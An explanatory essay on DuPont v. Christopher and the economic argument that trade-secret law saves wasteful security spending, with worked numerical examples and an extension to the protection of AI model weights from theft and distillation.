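# DuPont v. Christopher and the argument that trade-secret law saves wasteful precautions

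## What is a trade secret, and why ask about AI model weights?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can be a soft drink formula, a search engine's ranking algorithm, a list of suppliers or a way of making a chemical. In the United States, the owner can sue a rival who steals a trade secret, and the thief can sometimes go to prison under federal law.

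Besides relying on the courts, owners protect their secrets with locks, guards, passwords and confidentiality agreements. The law can replace some of these precautions, since a spy who fears a lawsuit may stay away even from a poorly guarded building. The question of how much owners should still spend on security came up in *DuPont v. Christopher*, a 1970 case in which a US appeals court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from the air was an improper way to learn its secrets. Several economists and legal scholars have since defended the result by arguing that legal protection of secrets saves money that owners would otherwise spend on guarding them and rivals would spend on spying. This is called the wasteful-precautions argument.

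The argument that trade-secret law saves wasteful precautions was originally about factories and formulas. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now hold a different sort of secret, large files of numbers known as model weights, and they have to decide how heavily to guard them. Extending the argument to weights is an inference that isn't in the older literature, and it depends on what the law protects and what weights are.

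### What an owner must prove

*The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley, 2008) breaks a trade-secret claim into three elements: valuable secret information, reasonable precautions and misappropriation.

Almost any kind of information can meet the first requirement. The federal statute, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces in full, covers financial, scientific, technical and engineering information, however it is stored, and explicitly includes programs and codes. But the information's value must come from its secrecy, which means that people who could profit from it must not generally know it or be able to find it out easily by proper means. Before 2016, the statute measured secrecy by what "the public" knew. Under the present wording, a technique that every chemist in the industry uses is not secret, even if it baffles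 most people.

The owner must also have taken reasonable precautions ("reasonable measures" in the federal statute). The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023) gives as examples sharing the information only with employees who need it, limiting access to buildings and files, requiring nondisclosure agreements, and securing computer networks. According to Lemley, courts require some precautions, but the precautions do not have to be completely effective.

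It is less clear why courts require any precautions. Lemley reports that some judges take precautions as a sign that the secret is worth a lawsuit, while others reason that if the owner was careful, a defendant who has the secret probably got it wrongfully. The requirement is in tension with the wasteful-precautions argument, because a law that is supposed to spare owners the cost of guarding their secrets protects only owners who do some guarding. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy* listed this among the drawbacks of trade-secret protection, since firms must buy locks and safes and may keep useful information from their own staff.

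The last term is misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing another's trade secret in a way the law forbids. In most disputes about strangers, the main question is whether the defendant used improper means. The federal definition includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. It excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is working out a secret by studying a product obtained lawfully. A rival may buy a soft drink and analyse it, but may not bribe the chemist who mixes it. Someone who buys the formula from the bribed chemist is also liable if they knew or had reason to know where it came from.

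To get a patent, an inventor must apply to the government and publish the invention. In return, the inventor gets a monopoly for about 20 years, even against a competitor who independently arrives at the same invention. Trade-secret protection requires no application and can last as long as the information stays secret. It can also cover things that no patent office would accept, such as a list of suppliers. But once the information becomes public, the protection is gone, and no later court judgment can restore it.

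Some inventors never have this choice. Lemley gives the example of the paper clip. Anyone who sees one knows how to make one, so its inventor can't keep the idea secret and can protect it only with a patent. Only owners who can hide something can spend too much on hiding it. For this reason, Lemley thinks the secrecy requirement directs trade-secret law at the right people, and he describes the law as a substitute for the physical and contractual barriers those owners would otherwise put up.

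### Where the American law comes from

English courts recognised a claim for damages over a stolen trade secret in 1817 and American courts in 1837, by Lemley's account. The main written sources are all from the twentieth century or later:

- The *Restatement of Torts* (1939), a summary of judge-made law by a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, treated taking a secret as a wrong of bad-faith competition and not as an invasion of property.
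- The Uniform Trade Secrets Act (1979) is a model text for state legislatures, and by 2023 every state except New York and North Carolina had adopted some version of it.
- The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made it a federal crime to steal a trade secret, whether for a foreign government or for commercial gain.
- The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners bring their own lawsuits under federal law and, in extraordinary circumstances, obtain a court order to seize stolen material before the accused has any warning.

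Owners often use these rights. The Congressional Research Service reported more than a thousand trade-secret cases a year in the federal district courts.

The wasteful-precautions argument relies on penalties to deter thieves. A person who steals a secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison, and one who steals for commercial gain faces up to 10. A company convicted of commercial theft can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. If a company steals a secret that would have cost it $300 million to develop, the fine could reach $900 million. If the company kept what it stole and faced no other penalty, theft would still be profitable on average if the chance of being convicted and fined the full amount was below one in three.

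In a civil suit, the court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay damages. The damages are either the owner's loss plus any further gain to the thief, or a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. None of these sums includes harm to anyone other than the owner, which hardly matters when the secret is a soft drink recipe but may matter a great deal when it is an AI model.

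### What model weights are

A current AI model is a program that uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer sets the weights by running the model on huge amounts of data and gradually adjusting them to improve the outputs. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

Most of the expense of a leading model lies in developing it, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, points out that the weights hold the result of that spending in a compact form, and says that a competitor who obtained them could offer the same service at negligible extra cost. This slightly understates the cost, because the competitor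 would still need suitable chips and software to run the model, though it would not need to train it.

Theft of model weights differs from most theft in two ways. First, the copy is identical to the original and works just as well, so the thief has nothing left to work out. Someone who photographs a chemical plant from the air, by contrast, still has to infer the process from the pipes and tanks, and may get it wrong. Second, the developer still has the weights and can go on selling access to the model, perhaps without knowing that anyone has copied them. Even after finding one copy, the developer can't be sure that the thief hasn't made others.

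Developers have a commercial reason to keep model weights secret, and they can do so while selling access to the model. Most users of a closed model send requests over the internet and see only the replies, so using the model does not reveal its weights in the way that looking at a paper clip reveals its shape. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end product of a laboratory's whole investment and warns that a foreign adversary who stole them could wipe out years of technological advantage.

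A further reason has no real counterpart in the soft-drink case. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons, and much of this training is stored in the weights. A thief could undo it and pass on an unrestricted version. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now push companies to deploy their models safely. The owner's lost sales are a private loss, but the damage done with an unrestricted model would fall on other people, which economists call an external harm.

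Closed weights appear to fit the federal statute's definition of a trade secret. They are stored technical information, and they are worth a great deal to a competitor who does not have them. Whether a particular developer has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret is a separate question. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reported in October 2026 that, according to attorneys, AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual property protection for AI is relatively thin.

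Spying on AI developers has also happened, if prosecutors are right. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, also from October 2026, describes the arrest of a former engineer accused of hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television to capture executives' confidential talk about the company's technology. The alleged target was conversation, not weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. An undetected copy would leave no public case, so this is weak evidence that such theft has never happened. Without a confirmed case to study, anyone reasoning about weight theft has to rely on analogies with other secrets.

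### Distillation and open weights

A competitor can get some of the benefit of a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually by sending the stronger "teacher" model many questions and training a "student" model to imitate the answers. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, and it may pick up only part of the teacher's ability. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI (2026)*, a survey of the field, therefore distinguishes distillation from theft of a model's weights.

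The law may well treat distillation differently from theft of the weights, too. Studying the answers of a product that is on sale resembles reverse engineering, which trade-secret law permits, though a distiller who lied to get access or broke a promise of secrecy would be easier to accuse of improper means. Spending more to secure the weights does not stop a customer from saving the model's answers.

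Other developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anybody can download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, which is why many people in the field avoid calling these models "open source". But the weights are no longer secret, and a person who downloads them has stolen nothing. Release cannot be undone, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, taking the files down from a website does not remove the copies people have already made. If stolen weights end up on the public internet, the owner cannot undo that either.

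Open models also affect what a closed model's secrecy is worth. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. In October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported researchers' view that China's embrace of open weights was narrowing its gap with the United States. If a free model will match a secret one within months, a thief gains mainly those months. A soft-drink formula can stay valuable for a century, though the AI developer's few months may be worth more.

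### The premises of the argument

The wasteful-precautions argument works only if the law deters the thief. A foreign intelligence service has much less to lose in an American court than a rival firm with offices and bank accounts in the United States. The owner must also respond to the law by spending less on guards, and evidence could show that firms don't do this. Finally, the spending avoided must be wasteful, meaning that it would protect the owner's profits and do nothing for anybody else. A roof built over a chemical plant only to block a photographer's view is clearly wasteful in this sense, but tight security around model weights may not be if it also keeps a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it.

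## What did the court decide in DuPont v. Christopher?

In March 1969 DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol, an alcohol the chemical industry uses as a raw material. The company said it had developed its own process through long and expensive research, and that this gave it an advantage over other producers. It had not patented the process. The finished plant would hide much of the process from view, but during construction anybody directly overhead could see parts of it.

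On 19 March two local photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over the site and took sixteen photographs, which they developed and delivered to a client. DuPont employees noticed the aeroplane circling, and by that afternoon the company had identified the photographers. It asked them the same day who had hired them, but they refused to say because the client wanted to remain anonymous.

This account comes from *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher* (Goldberg, 1970), Judge Goldberg's opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Oswald adds in *The 50th Anniversary of E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* that the photographers were father and son.

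DuPont sued the Christophers because it had nobody else to sue. It alleged that a skilled person could deduce the secret process from the photographs. It asked for damages and for court orders to stop the photographs from circulating and prevent anyone from taking more.

### An appeal before any trial

The Christophers asked the trial court to dismiss the suit, mainly on the ground that DuPont had failed to state a claim, meaning that the law gave it no remedy even if everything it alleged was true. They also asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Meanwhile, they again refused under questioning to name their client, and DuPont asked the court to make them answer. On 5 June 1969 the trial judge denied the Christophers' requests and granted DuPont's, but let the Christophers take an interlocutory appeal, which is an appeal in the middle of a case. The only question on appeal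 was whether DuPont had stated a claim.

To decide whether a complaint states a claim, a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether they amount to a legal wrong. The Fifth Circuit therefore didn't need to determine what had happened at Beaumont, and it heard no witnesses.

The court also had to apply Texas law. A federal court could hear the dispute because DuPont and the Christophers came from different states, but in such cases the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *Erie* requires federal judges to follow state law. No Texas court had faced a case like this one, so Goldberg had to predict what the Texas courts would do. He said the judges must "sensitize our Erie antennae" for this task. The Texas Supreme Court remained free to decide later that his prediction was wrong.

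### Improper means without a broken law

The Christophers argued that they had done nothing illegal because they had stayed in public airspace, complied with aviation standards, owed DuPont no duty of confidence and deceived nobody. In their view, a person takes a trade secret wrongfully only by trespassing, breaking some other law or betraying a confidence. Goldberg conceded that all the earlier cases had involved at least one of these, but he did not think Texas courts would limit liability to them.

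He started from *Hyde v. Huffines*, a 1958 case in which the Texas Supreme Court had adopted the rule in the *Restatement of Torts*. Under that rule, someone who discloses or uses another's secret is liable if they discovered it by improper means or if the disclosure or use breaches a confidence. The Christophers pointed to a later Texas case, *Furr's v. United Specialty Advertising*, in which the court had written that the owner could recover only if the defendant had obtained the secret through a breach of confidence.

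Goldberg answered that the plaintiff in *Furr's* had no secret to protect. It had revealed its whole advertising scheme to the public and had told the defendant about it while trying to sell it, so the court had no reason to consider what other conduct might be improper. Also, if a breach of confidence were the only wrong, the *Restatement*'s separate rule on improper means would have no purpose.

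This refutes the claim that only a breach of confidence counts. It doesn't show that aerial photography is improper, because the separate rule would still have a purpose if it covered only burglary, fraud and other acts that are already illegal. For that conclusion, Goldberg relied on the *Restatement*'s commentary, under which a means can be improper even if it harms nothing except the owner's interest in the secret. Its examples include lying to obtain information, tapping telephone wires, eavesdropping and "other espionage". The drafters thought a complete list impossible, and described improper means in general as those that fall below "the generally accepted standards of commercial morality and reasonable conduct".

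Goldberg then used Texas cases to distinguish discovering a secret from taking it. The Texas Supreme Court had approved the view that the proper way to learn a competitor's process is to inspect and analyse the product. Another Texas court had said that a competitor should not gain by obtaining the knowledge unfairly "without paying the price expended by the discoverer". Goldberg concluded from these cases that a rival may use a secret process that it works out from the finished product or through its own research, but may not avoid that work by taking the process without permission while the owner is taking reasonable precautions.

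Goldberg then stated the rule more broadly, writing that it is improper to learn a process without spending the time and money to discover it independently, unless the owner reveals it or fails to take reasonable precautions. Taken literally, this would cover a methanol engineer who happened to look out of an airliner's window at the right moment, since the engineer would have spent nothing on discovering the process and DuPont would not have revealed it voluntarily. Goldberg probably did not mean to go so far, since he stressed that the Christophers had flown over the plant deliberately, and he condemned "deviousness" elsewhere. But the word "improper" adds little to the broad rule, because almost any shortcut to a well-guarded secret would qualify.

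On DuPont's version of events, the Christophers had clearly acted improperly. They had photographed from the air something that DuPont was trying to hide, and had given the pictures to a client who knew how they had got them. Goldberg concluded that DuPont had a valid claim against the photographers and could also stop the client from using the information. The client could still have made methanol by the same process if it had discovered the process through its own research.

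### Morality and the cost of a roof

Goldberg gave two kinds of reason for treating the flight as improper, and he moved between them without saying so. One kind was moral. He wrote that industrial espionage had become "a popular sport" in parts of industry, but that believing in free competition did not oblige judges to accept "the law of the jungle" in business. He added that "our ethos has never given moral sanction to piracy".

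Commercial morality was already a familiar idea in trade-secret law. Oswald (2020), in *The Role of "Commercial Morality" in Trade Secret Doctrine*, counted 21 trade-secret cases that used the term in the seventeen years before *Christopher*. She also found that courts invoke it without defining it, and sometimes use it in place of careful analysis. That criticism fits this opinion, because Goldberg offered no evidence of what business people in 1969 thought about photographing a competitor's building site. If this kind of espionage really was a popular sport in some industries, the generally accepted standards there may have been lower than the ones he applied.

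The other reason was the cost of defence. Goldberg wrote that making DuPont put a roof over the unfinished plant would "impose an enormous expense to prevent nothing more than a school boy's trick". The roof would have been useful only until the plant was complete. He also wrote that courts must stop tolerating espionage when protection against it costs "so much that the spirit of inventiveness is dampened". He was concerned about incentives, because a company that has to pay for extreme defences earns less from its research and so may do less of it. The economists' later argument is broader, since it treats spending on the roof as a waste even if DuPont would have done just as much research anyway.

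Oswald's longer article presents the sentence about inventiveness as an appeal to commercial morality. Her anniversary article connects it with the balance between free competition and incentives to innovate. The second reading is better because the sentence is about how the cost of protection affects invention, and a person could accept it without thinking the Christophers had behaved badly.

Both reasons favoured DuPont in this case, but one can apply without the other. Suppose DuPont could have hidden the equipment under a few hundred dollars' worth of tarpaulin. The flight would have been just as devious, so the moral reason would still apply, but DuPont would not have faced an enormous expense. Or suppose any competent chemist could work out a secret recipe from the finished product, and disguising the product would cost millions. Goldberg would still let the chemist go ahead, because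 analysing a product is a proper way to learn about it.

Near the end of the opinion, Goldberg combined the two in what he called a commandment, which forbids taking a trade secret "through deviousness" when "countervailing defenses are not reasonably available". This wording requires both conditions, so the owner who could have used a cheap tarpaulin might well lose. The owner might also lose for the simpler reason that leaving a valuable secret uncovered when a tarpaulin would hide it is arguably a failure to take reasonable precautions.

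### How much the owner must still do

The decision left some forms of watching a competitor lawful. Goldberg said that the law does not protect everything out of plain view or forbid all information people obtain with optical aids. He said that competition needs "breathing room" for companies to observe one another, and that a competitor must be able to compare prices and examine a rival's products for their quality, components and methods of manufacture.

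Owners also have to protect themselves to some extent. "Perhaps ordinary fences and roofs must be built to shut out incursive eyes," Goldberg wrote, but owners do not have to protect their secrets from "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable" forms of spying that had become possible. He still excused DuPont from putting a roof over its building site, presumably because a finished factory has a roof anyway, while a cover over the site would be an extra structure built only to block the view.

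The words "unanticipated", "undetectable" and "unpreventable" do not fit the facts of the case well. DuPont's employees detected the aeroplane on the day of the flight, though too late to keep the pictures from the client. If this sort of espionage was common and the flight was a simple trick, a large chemical company might have anticipated it. DuPont could also have prevented it by paying for a roof. The passage makes the most sense if "unpreventable" means "not preventable at a reasonable cost". Goldberg went on to say that courts may require reasonable precautions against "predatory eyes" but not "an impenetrable fortress", which supports this reading.

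On this reading, the precautions an owner must take can change. If temporary covers became cheap, or if spying from aeroplanes became common, a court could expect a company in DuPont's position to cover its site. Goldberg left room for this by writing that the meaning of "improper" depends on "time, place, and circumstances" and by declining to list forbidden methods.

His holding on photography itself was more definite. Taking pictures from the air, "from whatever altitude", was an improper way to discover the secrets that construction had exposed at the plant. This was so even if the flight was lawful, so he said the court did not need to ask whether it had violated federal aviation regulations. Oswald, like many who retell the case, describes the Christophers as having broken no law. The Christophers claimed this, but the court never decided whether it was true.

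### What nobody ever proved

Since the appeal came before any trial, the opinion contains much less about DuPont's conduct than the case's reputation might suggest. Goldberg described none of the "special precautions" that DuPont alleged it had taken. He presented them as an allegation in his account of the facts, but a few pages later he wrote, as if this were established, that DuPont "was making reasonable efforts to preserve its secrecy".

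Within months of the decision, Winfrey (1970) pointed out in a law-journal article, *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, that the court had not specified the precautions. Winfrey guessed that they were fences or similar barriers around the construction area. Oswald's anniversary article presents it as fact that DuPont had shielded the secret parts of the plant at ground level. That may well be true, but the court did not make that finding.

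The cost of the roof is just as uncertain. Goldberg called it enormous without giving a figure or citing evidence, and he put no value on the process the roof would have protected, so readers can't tell from the opinion whether the roof would have been a bad investment. To use invented figures, a $1 million roof would be absurd if the secret were worth $200,000 to DuPont, but it could be sensible if the secret were worth $50 million and spying were likely. Whether the process was secret and whether anyone could have reconstructed it from sixteen photographs were also still open questions.

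The Fifth Circuit affirmed the trial judge's decision on 20 July 1970 and sent the case back to the trial court to deal with these matters. On 25 August it denied the Christophers' request for a rehearing, and none of its judges requested a vote on whether the full court should reconsider. Quimbee's *E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher*, a summary for law students, cites the Supreme Court's 1971 order declining to hear the case.

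The case never went to trial. Oswald reports that, once it was back in the lower court, the two sides asked for its dismissal together. Parties often do this after a settlement, but she mentions no terms. She also reports that the client's identity had still not come out, even though the trial judge had ordered the Christophers to reveal it. Oswald calls the client a competitor, which is a natural guess, but Goldberg wrote only of an unknown third party. The case therefore ended without any finding that the photographs revealed a trade secret, that the client used them or that DuPont lost money.

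### The first commentators

In his December 1970 note in the *St. Mary's Law Journal*, Winfrey welcomed the decision as "a step in the right direction". He saw it as continuing an older line of thought. In 1917, in a case involving another DuPont company, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had written that calling a trade secret "property" explained very little. Holmes instead emphasized that the defendant had learned the facts in confidence and had to act in good faith. Later courts applied this idea by asking how the defendant had actually learned the secret. It was no defence that he could have learned it honestly.

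This history supports Goldberg's attention to the Christophers' methods, but he went well beyond Holmes. Holmes's defendant was wrong to use the secret because he had accepted it in confidence. The Christophers had accepted nothing from DuPont, so Goldberg had to hold that the spying itself was wrong. Winfrey notes that the court did not require a breach of confidence, but doesn't dwell on how this differs from Holmes's case.

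Winfrey thought the rule would help inventors by protecting them from unscrupulous spying, and competitors by still letting them gather information wherever an owner had not taken reasonable precautions. He also cited a 1923 note in the *Columbia Law Review*. By his summary, its argument was that free rein for spies would destroy the impetus to develop new products. So someone had linked espionage to the incentive to invent at least 47 years before Goldberg did. Winfrey included the absence of reasonable defences in his statement of the holding, but he never mentioned the roof or what it would have cost.

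*E. I. duPont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (Cheatham, 1971), a case note in the *Southwestern Law Journal*, is subtitled "Toward a Higher Standard of Commercial Morality". The subtitle closely follows a line Goldberg had quoted from *Hyde*, where the Texas Supreme Court said that the law tended to enforce "higher standards of commercial morality in the business world".

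## Why did Friedman, Landes and Posner think the decision saved money?

Ten years after *DuPont v. Christopher*, the legal scholar Edmund Kitch interpreted the decision in economic terms in *The Law and Economics of Rights in Valuable Information* (1980). According to Lemley, Kitch thought the court wanted to prevent "wasteful expenditures", though not necessarily excessive secrecy. These concerns are separate because a roof over a building site costs money whether or not anybody would have gained from seeing what was under it. Kitch's interpretation depends only on that cost. He also suggested that it makes no sense to require owners to prove they guarded their secrets, except perhaps as evidence that they had a secret.

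In *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (1991), Friedman, Landes and Posner complained that trade-secret law was still "a neglected orphan in economic analysis", with Kitch's work as an exception. All three taught at the University of Chicago Law School, and Posner was also a federal appeals judge. They call their analysis tentative and speculative, but their short article models the wasteful-precautions argument mathematically, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

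### A law of borrowed wrongs

According to Friedman and colleagues, the defendant in most trade-secret cases has done something the law would forbid even if no secret were involved. For example, an employee who sells a secret recipe breaks a contract, and a burglar who copies it trespasses. The secret matters mainly because the court considers its commercial value when setting damages. In a sense, they write, there is no law of trade secrets, only contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass) applied to people who take information.

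Friedman, Landes and Posner treat *Christopher* as an exception. The Christophers had promised DuPont nothing and, as the three read the opinion, had not trespassed, so the only right they could have violated was a right in the secret itself. Like Oswald, Friedman and colleagues assume that the unknown client was a competitor.

A trade-secret right is much weaker than ordinary ownership. A person who leaves an umbrella on a train still owns it, but a competitor may use a secret that its owner has carelessly let slip, as Posner pointed out in *Intellectual Property* (2005). The competitor may also use a secret that it learns by reverse engineering or its own research.

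These limits are hard to explain if the law exists only to reward inventors, because an inventor loses just as much money when a rival takes a product apart as when a rival bribes an engineer. Chiang (2025) similarly complains in *The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law* that the standard economic account does little to explain why liability requires improper conduct, or why inventors must go on protecting a secret after they have made the invention. Friedman and colleagues do explain the rule about improper conduct, and their explanation is the part of their article most relevant to DuPont's roof.

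### Why the law forbids only some ways of learning a secret

Friedman, Landes and Posner begin with spying between countries. Governments punish foreigners who bribe officials or steal documents, but let each other station military attachés in their capitals, knowing the attachés will look around. The three suggest that both sides gain from this. A country that wants to deter its enemies has to show them some of its strength, and trained foreign observers are more convincing than boasts.

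Companies are in similar positions because each produces information and also uses information that others have produced. Suppose they had to agree on rules before knowing who would have the secrets and who would want them. Every company would like to learn from its competitors and keep its own secrets, but it can't fully do both. Friedman and colleagues think the law strikes a balance by forbidding only the most costly ways of uncovering secrets. These methods are costly mainly because they lead companies to spend money on defences.

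Friedman, Landes and Posner consider what would happen if courts refused to enforce employees' promises of secrecy. Employers might divide a job among more people so that each person knows less. They might also hire relatives, even incompetent ones, because relatives are more likely to be loyal and the family can punish those who aren't. These precautions would make the company less efficient every day, even if no one ever stole a secret, whereas a court would need to act only when someone did.

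But the cost of defence cannot be the only test. Lemley asks why it isn't also unlawful to analyse a competitor's chemical, or to learn its prices by walking through its shop, since these are cheap ways to get information that would be expensive to hide. This is a good objection to Goldberg's remark about the roof if we treat that remark as a general rule. Friedman and colleagues can answer it only by counting a method's benefits as well as the cost of defending against it.

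They think reverse engineering has considerable benefits. Engineers who take apart a rival's product often learn how to improve it, so the members of an industry might agree in advance to let everyone do it. The article cites a 1984 statute on semiconductor chips that distinguishes piracy from acceptable reverse engineering, which takes substantial investment and innovation. Because the work is expensive, the imitator does not get a completely free ride. It would also be hard to prove in court that a rival had studied the product rather than done its own research.

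Friedman, Landes and Posner admit that if reverse engineering is lawful, manufacturers may spend money making their products harder to analyse, which is as much a defensive expense as a roof over DuPont's plant. They also doubt that the owner is clearly in the best position to prevent reverse engineering, since the competitor knows what it is doing and could stop. They therefore argue for allowing it because they judge that its benefits exceed its costs, but they measure neither.

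Accidental loss is a simpler case because the owner can usually prevent it more cheaply than anyone else. A company can lock a drawer, but if its competitors were liable for using secrets that reached them by accident, they would have to examine everything they received and work out whether someone had lost it. Economists who study accidents use the same reasoning to put responsibility on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost.

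The law is somewhat less generous to the finder than this account suggests. Lemley notes that the Uniform Trade Secrets Act covers people who know they have acquired a secret by accident or mistake. This exception fits the economics quite well. A competitor that already knows the document is a lost secret does not have to examine anything, so the main reason for letting it use the document no longer applies.

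With theft, comparing the costs of prevention favours a ban. The owner may need expensive defences, while the thief can prevent the theft by not spying, which saves the money that spying would have used. Reverse engineering is also a substitute for theft, so a law that punishes only theft gives competitors a reason to reverse engineer products instead of stealing secrets.

### What the owner minimises

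Friedman and colleagues then set out the owner's decision as a piece of algebra. A company can lose a secret worth L by theft, with probability p, or by lawful means, with probability q. Lawful means here include both accidents and reverse engineering. The company can spend x to make theft less likely and y to make lawful loss less likely. To keep things simple, they assume that it sells a single unit at a fixed price and that its other costs don't change. It chooses x and y to minimise:

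[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) + pq]L + x + y

The three terms in the brackets are the chance that only theft occurs, the chance that only lawful loss occurs, and the chance that both occur. The company loses L only once, even if a thief and an honest rival both get the secret. If p is 20% and q is 30%, the terms are 14%, 24% and 6%, so the chance of losing the secret is 44%, not 50%.

Friedman and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of protection reduces the risk by less than the dollar before. The company should therefore go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives two conditions:

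- **Spending against theft (x):** the reduction in the chance of theft from the last dollar, multiplied by L and by the chance that the secret would not be lost lawfully, must equal one dollar.
- **Spending against lawful loss (y):** the reduction in the chance of lawful loss from the last dollar, multiplied by L and by the chance that nobody steals the secret, must equal one dollar.

Each condition includes the other risk because stopping a thief doesn't save the secret if a competitor works it out anyway. If q, the chance of that happening, is 30%, a guard who prevents a theft saves the secret only 70% of the time.

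The conditions also imply that companies will spend more on protecting more valuable secrets. Friedman and colleagues use this elsewhere in the article to explain why someone might not patent a modest invention. A patent application has substantial fixed costs even if the invention isn't worth much, but an owner needs few guards for a secret that few people want to steal.

If the law begins to punish theft, some thieves stay away, so p is lower at every level of spending on guards. Guards then have fewer thefts to prevent, so the last dollar is no longer worth spending and the owner reduces x. Friedman and colleagues add that x will also be lower than it would be under a law that punished every kind of loss. Actual trade-secret law does not punish accidents or reverse engineering, so q is higher than it would be under the broader law, and protecting a secret from thieves is less worthwhile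 if it may well get out in another way.

Owners have more reason to spend money preventing lawful losses, such as reverse engineering, when theft becomes less likely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a secret is worth $100 million and a design change would reduce the chance of reverse engineering by five percentage points. If the chance of theft is 50%, the change is worth $2.5 million to the owner, because half the time a thief will take the secret anyway. If the chance of theft falls to 10%, the change is worth $4.5 million. An owner who could make the change for $3 million would do so only in the second case.

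Owners can therefore end up spending some of what the law saves them on fences on awkward product designs. For this reason, Friedman and colleagues claim that the law saves money only in comparison with having no legal protection against theft. They do not claim that an owner's total costs must be lower than under a law that protected secrets against every kind of loss.

### Two doubts within the article

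The prediction that x falls depends on the assumption that the law is a substitute for guards. The law could also be a complement that makes guards more useful. A security camera, for example, is more useful if a court will act on the recording. If this effect were strong enough, better legal protection would lead companies to install more cameras.

Friedman, Landes and Posner mention the possibility but think it unlikely. They point out that a company could do a lot to prevent theft even if stealing secrets were legal, such as screening its employees more carefully or installing better security systems, and they say it will do less of this if thieves also face legal penalties. This last claim mostly restates their conclusion. They also appeal to diminishing returns, but that only means each added guard helps less than the one before. They must separately assume that a guard becomes less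 useful when the law deters some of the thieves. That is plausible for a fence, which stops fewer people if fewer people come, but less plausible for a camera or a visitor log.

The other doubt concerns L, which is a loss to the owner but not entirely a loss to society. A competitor that learns a better way of making methanol can use it, and customers may get cheaper methanol. If the owner loses $100 million and everyone else gains $70 million, society loses only $30 million from the disclosure. Friedman and colleagues accept that reducing the owner's total expected cost is therefore not always good for society.

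Theft of a secret differs from theft of a car because it can benefit society by breaking the owner's monopoly on the information, which can lead to lower prices or better products. But inventors who expect to be robbed have less reason to invent. Friedman and colleagues say that if these two effects cancel exactly, one can analyse the theft of a secret like any other theft. They don't show that the effects cancel, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

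Later writers have not settled the matter either. Franzoni (2020) describes the same trade-off in *Trade secrets law*. Strong protection is likely to encourage invention, but also to slow the spread of knowledge and prevent competition. Posner wrote in 2005 that economists did not know whether the existing system of intellectual property rights did more good than harm. Besen and Raskind (1991), who introduced the symposium that included the original article, found the article's approach useful but were "less sanguine" about the efficiency of intellectual property law. They wanted more empirical work to test either view.

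The doubt about L is a smaller problem for the claim about saved spending than for the claim that preventing theft is good. A company that builds a roof uses up steel and labour, and nobody else gains them. The wasteful-precautions argument is therefore strongest when the law reduces spending on security and leaves the amount of theft unchanged. This can happen, but only under rather particular assumptions.

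### An example with numbers

The following example is illustrative and does not come from the article. Suppose a secret is worth $100 million to its owner and nobody can learn it lawfully, so L is 100 (in millions of dollars) and q is zero. The chance of theft is:

p = d × 0.5 × e^(−0.2x)

Here x is spending on guards in millions of dollars, and e is about 2.718. The undeterred share, d, is the fraction of the theft risk that remains once thieves face legal penalties. Without penalties, d is 1, and an owner who spends nothing has a 50% chance of losing the secret. Each extra $1 million spent on guards reduces the remaining risk by about 18%.

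Let p be the chance of theft. Spending a little more on guards reduces p at a rate of 0.2p per million dollars. Since the secret is worth $100 million, each extra million saves the owner $20 million × p in expected losses. More spending is worthwhile until this saving falls to $1 million, which happens when p is 5%.

Without a legal deterrent, the owner has to spend about $11.5 million to bring the risk down from 50% to 5%. If the law cuts d to 0.2, the risk is 10% before the owner spends anything, and bringing it down to 5% costs about $3.5 million.

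| | No legal deterrent (d = 1) | Legal deterrent (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft with no guards | 50% | 10% |
| Spending on guards | $11.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Chance of theft with guards | 5% | 5% |
| Expected loss from theft | $5 million | $5 million |
| Owner's total expected cost | $16.5 million | $8.5 million |

The owner is about $8 million better off, and the whole gain is money no longer spent on guards. Theft is exactly as likely as before, so it makes no difference here whether competitors and consumers would benefit from one. (The cost of running the courts, which the example leaves out, would reduce the gain.)

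The owner could instead keep spending $11.5 million under the new law and reduce the chance of theft to 1%. But the extra $8 million would lower the expected loss by only $4 million, so it would be a bad investment for the owner, and also for society if a theft does no external harm.

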